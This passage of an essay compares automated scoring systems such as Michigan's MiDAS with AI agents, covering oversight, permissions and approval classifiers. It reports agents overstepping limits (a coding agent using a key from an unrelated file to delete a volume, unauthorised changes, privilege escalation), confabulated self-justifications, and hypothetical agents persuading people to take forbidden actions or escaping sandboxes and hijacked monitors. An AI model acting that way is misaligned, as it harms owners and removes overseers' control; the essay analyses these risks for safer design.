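| **Goal-directedness** | How far it acts as if built to achieve a measurable objective | Low: it applied the same rules whatever they brought in | High |
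| **Long-term planning** | How far its decisions build on one another towards a goal, or look far ahead | Low: it followed a sequence that people had set | High on long tasks |

Michigan's agency gained financially from fraud findings, but MiDAS did not adjust its behaviour to produce more of them. If MiDAS had tried several wordings of the questionnaire and kept whichever led to the most penalties, it would have been more goal-directed, even though it could still only send letters, add penalties and collect money.

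Chan and colleagues say that the factory robots mentioned earlier have no agency, however long they run without a human operator. A welding robot acts on the world as directly as any agent, but the factory confines the effects of its actions. The example depends on this confinement, which none of the four marks measures. MiDAS was as rigid as a factory robot, but its effects were not confined in this way, because employers and landlords also acted on its findings.

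Chan and colleagues also attribute diffuse, delayed harm to automated decisions. One case is a rent-setting algorithm that, according to evidence they mention, may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Each recommendation might add only a little to one tenant's rent, so an auditor who checked the recommendations one at a time could miss the effect.

They still see two differences between agents and the automated decision systems that researchers had mostly studied. An agent receives a task without instructions on how to do it, and it can make decisions in an open-ended environment over a long period. Both differences concern how a system chooses its actions, and neither reduces the harm from a fixed pipeline.

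### Four systems compared

Four practical questions help show how a scoring system still differs from an agent when its scores trigger actions automatically. One is whether programmers decided beforehand which step can follow which. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* uses this test to separate "workflows," which follow paths that programmers wrote, from agents, which control their own process and adapt it to the results so far.

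| | Credit score read by a lender | MiDAS | Recommender trained to increase viewing | Coding agent with a shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Can the owner list the endpoints beforehand?** | Yes, for the loan | Yes, for the agency's own actions | Yes, for what appears on the page, but not for how viewers respond | Only in part |
| **Does anything search for new routes to a goal?** | No | No | Yes, during training | Yes, during each task |
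| **Is the wiring fixed?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, though training changes the ranking | No |
| **Can someone trace an error to a stage?** | Often, to the report, the formula or the cut-off | Yes, with access to the records | Rarely, because effects build up over many recommendations | Often to a command, less often to a reason |

MiDAS is much more like the credit score than like the coding agent. In a comment on *Tools want to become agents*, a reader compares a high-frequency trading program, which buys and sells within fractions of a second, to a shotgun rigged to fire when someone opens a door. The comparison also fits MiDAS. A rigged shotgun can kill an innocent visitor, but if the door stays shut, it doesn't look for another way to reach someone.

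An agent in MiDAS's place, told to recover as much money as possible, might have discovered that people who had moved house rarely appealed, and then pursued them first, even if nobody had written or thought of that rule.

The recommender is harder to classify. It only ranks videos, and the website's code builds the page from that ranking. But some recommenders learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and keeps those that earn the most reward. Chan and colleagues report that Meta, YouTube and Spotify have used this method in live products.

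Suppose a viewer who is shown video A would watch it for 10 minutes today and spend another 10 minutes on the site tomorrow. If shown video B instead, the same viewer would watch for only 8 minutes today but spend 15 minutes on the site tomorrow. A recommender trained to increase today's viewing puts A first, while one trained to increase the total over both days puts B first, because 23 minutes is more than 20. B might be the first lesson of a good course, or it might leave the viewer worried and looking for news. The recommender can learn that B leads to more total time without distinguishing between these explanations.

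This recommender has a bounded output and fixed wiring, but it searches for ways to reach a goal, and those ways work by affecting what people do. That makes it closer to an agent than MiDAS, even though it can only arrange a page and MiDAS could take someone's money.

The agent can be easier to investigate than the recommender. Its software can record every command, so an investigator can find the one that deleted a file. Finding out why the agent chose that command is harder. Shavit and colleagues warn that an agent asked to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to make up its reasoning, and that it does not always rely on the reasoning it writes down beforehand.

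### A difference in kind

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, make the best recent case that agents differ in kind from credit risk models, spam filters and image classifiers. They call those models "static" because they turn an input into an output in one step and usually keep no memory of earlier cases. An agent makes a sequence of decisions, each of which can depend on the results of the last. They argue that nobody can fully predict an agent's behaviour from its design, so people have to study it by observation and experiment, as biologists study animals.

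A fixed pipeline of five stages with two possible results each has at most 2⁵ = 32 paths, so an auditor could write down what happens to a claimant on every one. No such list exists for the coding agent, because it chooses each step as it runs. PocketOS's agent searched an unrelated file for a key and used it to delete a volume, though no programmer had written those steps.

However, the contrast leaves out systems like MiDAS. Cherep and colleagues describe static systems as decision aids whose output a human interprets before deciding how to act, but MiDAS often acted without a human doing this. A defender of the contrast can answer that agents are different because only they put together actions that nobody foresaw, not because they act. MiDAS also acted, but along paths its designers had laid down.

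A system with few possible outputs can still behave in ways that its designers' tests don't reveal. Cherep and colleagues describe research on simulated robots in which a controller had only two outputs, fully on and fully off. It scored as well on standard tests as ordinary controllers, which can also use intermediate settings, but moving this way could damage a real robot, a risk that the scores didn't reflect.

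A system can also change from one kind to the other without any change to the model inside it. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells the story of a language model that only predicts text and has no memory or goals of its own. When its user asks for a better way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, the model replies with a short program that would prompt it for ideas, prompt it again for code to carry out each idea, and run the resulting code. The user reads the program but doesn't run it. If the user had run it, the model and the program together would have been an agent.

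The essay concludes that the danger comes from optimisation, the search for whatever works best, and that agents are only an effective means the search is likely to find. But its story doesn't refute a difference in kind between scoring systems and agents if we classify the whole system, including whatever runs the model's output. The story also doesn't apply to a credit score, because a number from 300 to 850 is not a program.

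### A difference of degree

Shavit and colleagues see no clear line between agents and other AI systems. They measure "agenticness" by the difficulty and range of a system's goals, the complexity of the surroundings it can handle, its ability to adapt to the unexpected, and its ability to act without supervision. A program that only labels questions as law or programming has simpler goals than one that answers them.

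The best argument for this view is that a scoring pipeline can become an agent in small steps. Mitchell and colleagues describe five levels, and the imaginary benefits agency could go through all of them.

| Level | What the model controls | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple processor** | Nothing about what the software does next | It summarises a claim for a clerk |
| **Router** | Which of several fixed paths to take | Its score sends the claim to payment or investigation |
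| **Tool call** | Which tool to use and what to enter | It chooses a database and types a search |
| **Multi-step agent** | What to do next and when to stop | It checks records until it reaches a conclusion |
| **Fully autonomous agent** | What new code to write and run | It writes a program to compare records in a new way |

Many real systems fall between a pipeline of scores and an agent. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) places software on a continuum by how much of a task it decides while running. Most of the business systems it covers had a fixed sequence with some steps left to a model. The user's role can also vary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* shows how developers could keep the same agent and tools but leave the user in charge, limit the user to approving actions, or let the user only watch.

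But some of these steps matter far more than others. If a model can only choose among tools with narrow functions, its owner can list what each tool does, but such a list is useless once the model can write and run any program. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop systems at the top level, because complete freedom to write and run code could let them override human control. A model at the "tool call" level can have much of the same freedom if one of its tools is a shell, where it can enter any command. The important threshold is therefore where the system's outputs reach a general-purpose interpreter, which may not be where a new level begins.

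Mitchell and colleagues also argue that the risk to people rises as they cede more control to a system. This may be true of two versions of the same system, but the scale is a poor guide to comparing harm between different systems. Michigan used MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud, yet MiDAS would have ranked only as a router even if a learned score had replaced its fixed rules.

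### Connections and permissions

Another view is that what a system can reach matters more than what type of system it is. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published guidance on AI agents with agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. In its announcement, CISA attributed new security risks to the systems' "autonomy and interconnectedness".

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates a hypothetical program that answers questions to help people make decisions. The program has little autonomy, because a human always decides. Its average risk score is 1.42, just below the 1.5 at which medium risk begins. But some programs of this type read medical or financial records, so the framework gives it a 3 for data sensitivity, and that score alone puts it in the high-risk tier. An agent that could reach only harmless data might get a lower rating.

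The missile alarm is the best argument for this view, since unplugging the launcher makes the same program harmless. Permissions are also easier to inspect than a model's behaviour, because an owner can check whether a program has a password for the live database without knowing how the program works.

Permissions are unlikely to be the whole explanation, for two reasons. First, models with identical tools made unauthorised changes at very different rates in the office tasks described earlier. Second, the owner may not know every connection a system has. CISA's list of risks includes privilege escalation, in which a system gains access nobody meant it to have. A reviewer can find a fixed pipeline's connections in its code, because it uses only those its programmers wrote, but an agent may use any access key it finds, so its owner has to check everything it can reach.

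These views conflict less than they seem to. A system's connections determine how much damage it can do. That damage is harder for its owner to list beforehand if the system searches for new routes or if its outputs reach a general-purpose interpreter. Developers can add either feature gradually.

### Agents with a list of approved actions

An agent's owner can combine some of its flexibility with a pipeline's limits by allowing it only certain actions. For example, a hotel's booking agent might be able to look up a reservation, move it to another date, or refund up to $100. If the hotel's software allows one refund per reservation and the agent handles 500 reservations a day, it can wrongly pay out at most $50,000 a day. It might also move all 500 guests to the wrong dates. Either error would be bad for the hotel, but the manager could have identified both risks beforehand.

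The limits are looser if the hotel also lets the agent send emails. Shavit and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an agent that can't take a forbidden action itself, so it emails a person and persuades them to do it. An agent that can only send text can therefore still cause many kinds of action through the people who read it. Shavit and colleagues suggest letting agents contact the outside world only through monitored channels. They also warn that fixed restrictions may work less well as agents become more capable, and that current sandboxes, which isolate a program from the rest of a computer, may not contain highly capable agents.

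They also suggest banning some actions, such as controlling weapons, and using a timer that stops the agent until a human lets it continue. The agent would need a person's approval each time it made a decision such as a large, irreversible payment. They add that a person who must approve many actions quickly has less chance to consider each one.

Users can undo these limits without realising it. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allow any program written in Python or a similar language. Such a rule lets the agent do almost anything the user's account can do, even though it looks like a single item on a list of approved actions. Claude Code now ignores these broad rules while its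 automatic check is on.

### Agents that act on scores

A score can also be one of the inputs an agent uses to decide what to do. Shavit and colleagues compare a program that classifies X-rays and other scans for a radiologist with an agent that could also write reports and ask patients follow-up questions. They argue that the agent would save the radiologist much more time. But a wrong label would also have wider effects. A radiologist using the classifier can check the label against the scan. By the time a radiologist reads the agent's report, the label may already have shaped that report and the questions the patient answered.

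The same happens when a bank passes a fraud score to an agent instead of to a fixed rule. The rule might freeze a card whenever the score is above 0.9. The agent might freeze the card, cancel the customer's scheduled payments and write to the shop. The customer could miss a rent payment as a result. The score's output space is unchanged, but "the decision it feeds" now includes everything the agent can do, so premise 3 of the containment claim fails.

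The agent might also correct the mistake. It could look at past purchases, see that the customer travels every spring, and leave the card alone. A fixed rule can't do this. Letting the agent read more records without letting it take more actions would keep much of this benefit at less risk, although the records may be sensitive.

### Scores that approve an agent's actions

Claude Code's allow-or-block classifier handles most of the approvals that users used to handle themselves. To compare the classifier with users, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands and the classifier caught 89%.

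| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Commands that fooled the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

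The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so they may have been less careful. But Anthropic reports that real users approve 97% of individual requests, and that the testers caught only about 5% of dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. People seem to pay more attention to an agent's overall plan, which real users reject 39% of the time.

A wrong "block" usually delays the agent while it looks for another way or asks the user. A wrong "allow" can do far more harm. When Anthropic reviewed real sessions, it graded harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file was a 0, deleting rows from a live database a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code a 10. A wrong "allow" from the classifier could lead to any of these.

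Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, harm of grade 7 or above that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with human approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison was not randomised, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. It supports using the classifier but doesn't put a limit on the worst case. To set a limit, the owner has to restrict what the agent can reach. Shavit and colleagues also warn that malicious text that takes control of an agent may also take control of the system monitoring it.

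### Will advisory systems start to act?

All these arrangements assume that people will keep limits that make a system less useful. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will push them to give AI systems more freedom to act. Gwern's simplest argument is that as programs get faster, human review accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay. If a program spends one minute on a loan application and an officer spends nine minutes checking it, making the program instantaneous cuts the total from ten minutes to nine, but removing the officer cuts it to one.

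People may also stop adding much to the result. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Later, people mostly just prepared openings.

Claude Code's history fits this argument. Anthropic made the classifier the default partly to spare users constant interruptions. It says that business customers who use the classifier propose about 25% more code changes, though the new mode may not have caused the increase. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise argues that AI companies are building agents because users want them.

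Gwern adds that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. An image classifier trained on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat would do better if it could select more cat photos to train on. This may well be true, but choosing training photos is a harmless action, and a classifier that does so can still return only "cat" or "dog" to its users.

Gwern notes that the researcher Eric Drexler expects narrow tools to outcompete agents economically, despite agents' advantages. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

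A system's actions can also stay narrowly limited when no human is involved. Trading programs act far too fast for anyone to approve each order, yet a program that can only place and cancel orders can't delete its owner's customer records. Gwern cites Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost it more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. The loss was large despite the limits, but it came from unwanted trades, a danger that any trading firm could have listed in advance.

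Competition for speed gives a lender a reason to remove the loan officer, but not to let the scoring program run arbitrary commands, because deciding on a loan requires only a few actions. A programmer, however, can't list beforehand every command that a useful coding agent will need, so a list short enough to make the agent's errors predictable would also stop it from doing much of the work.
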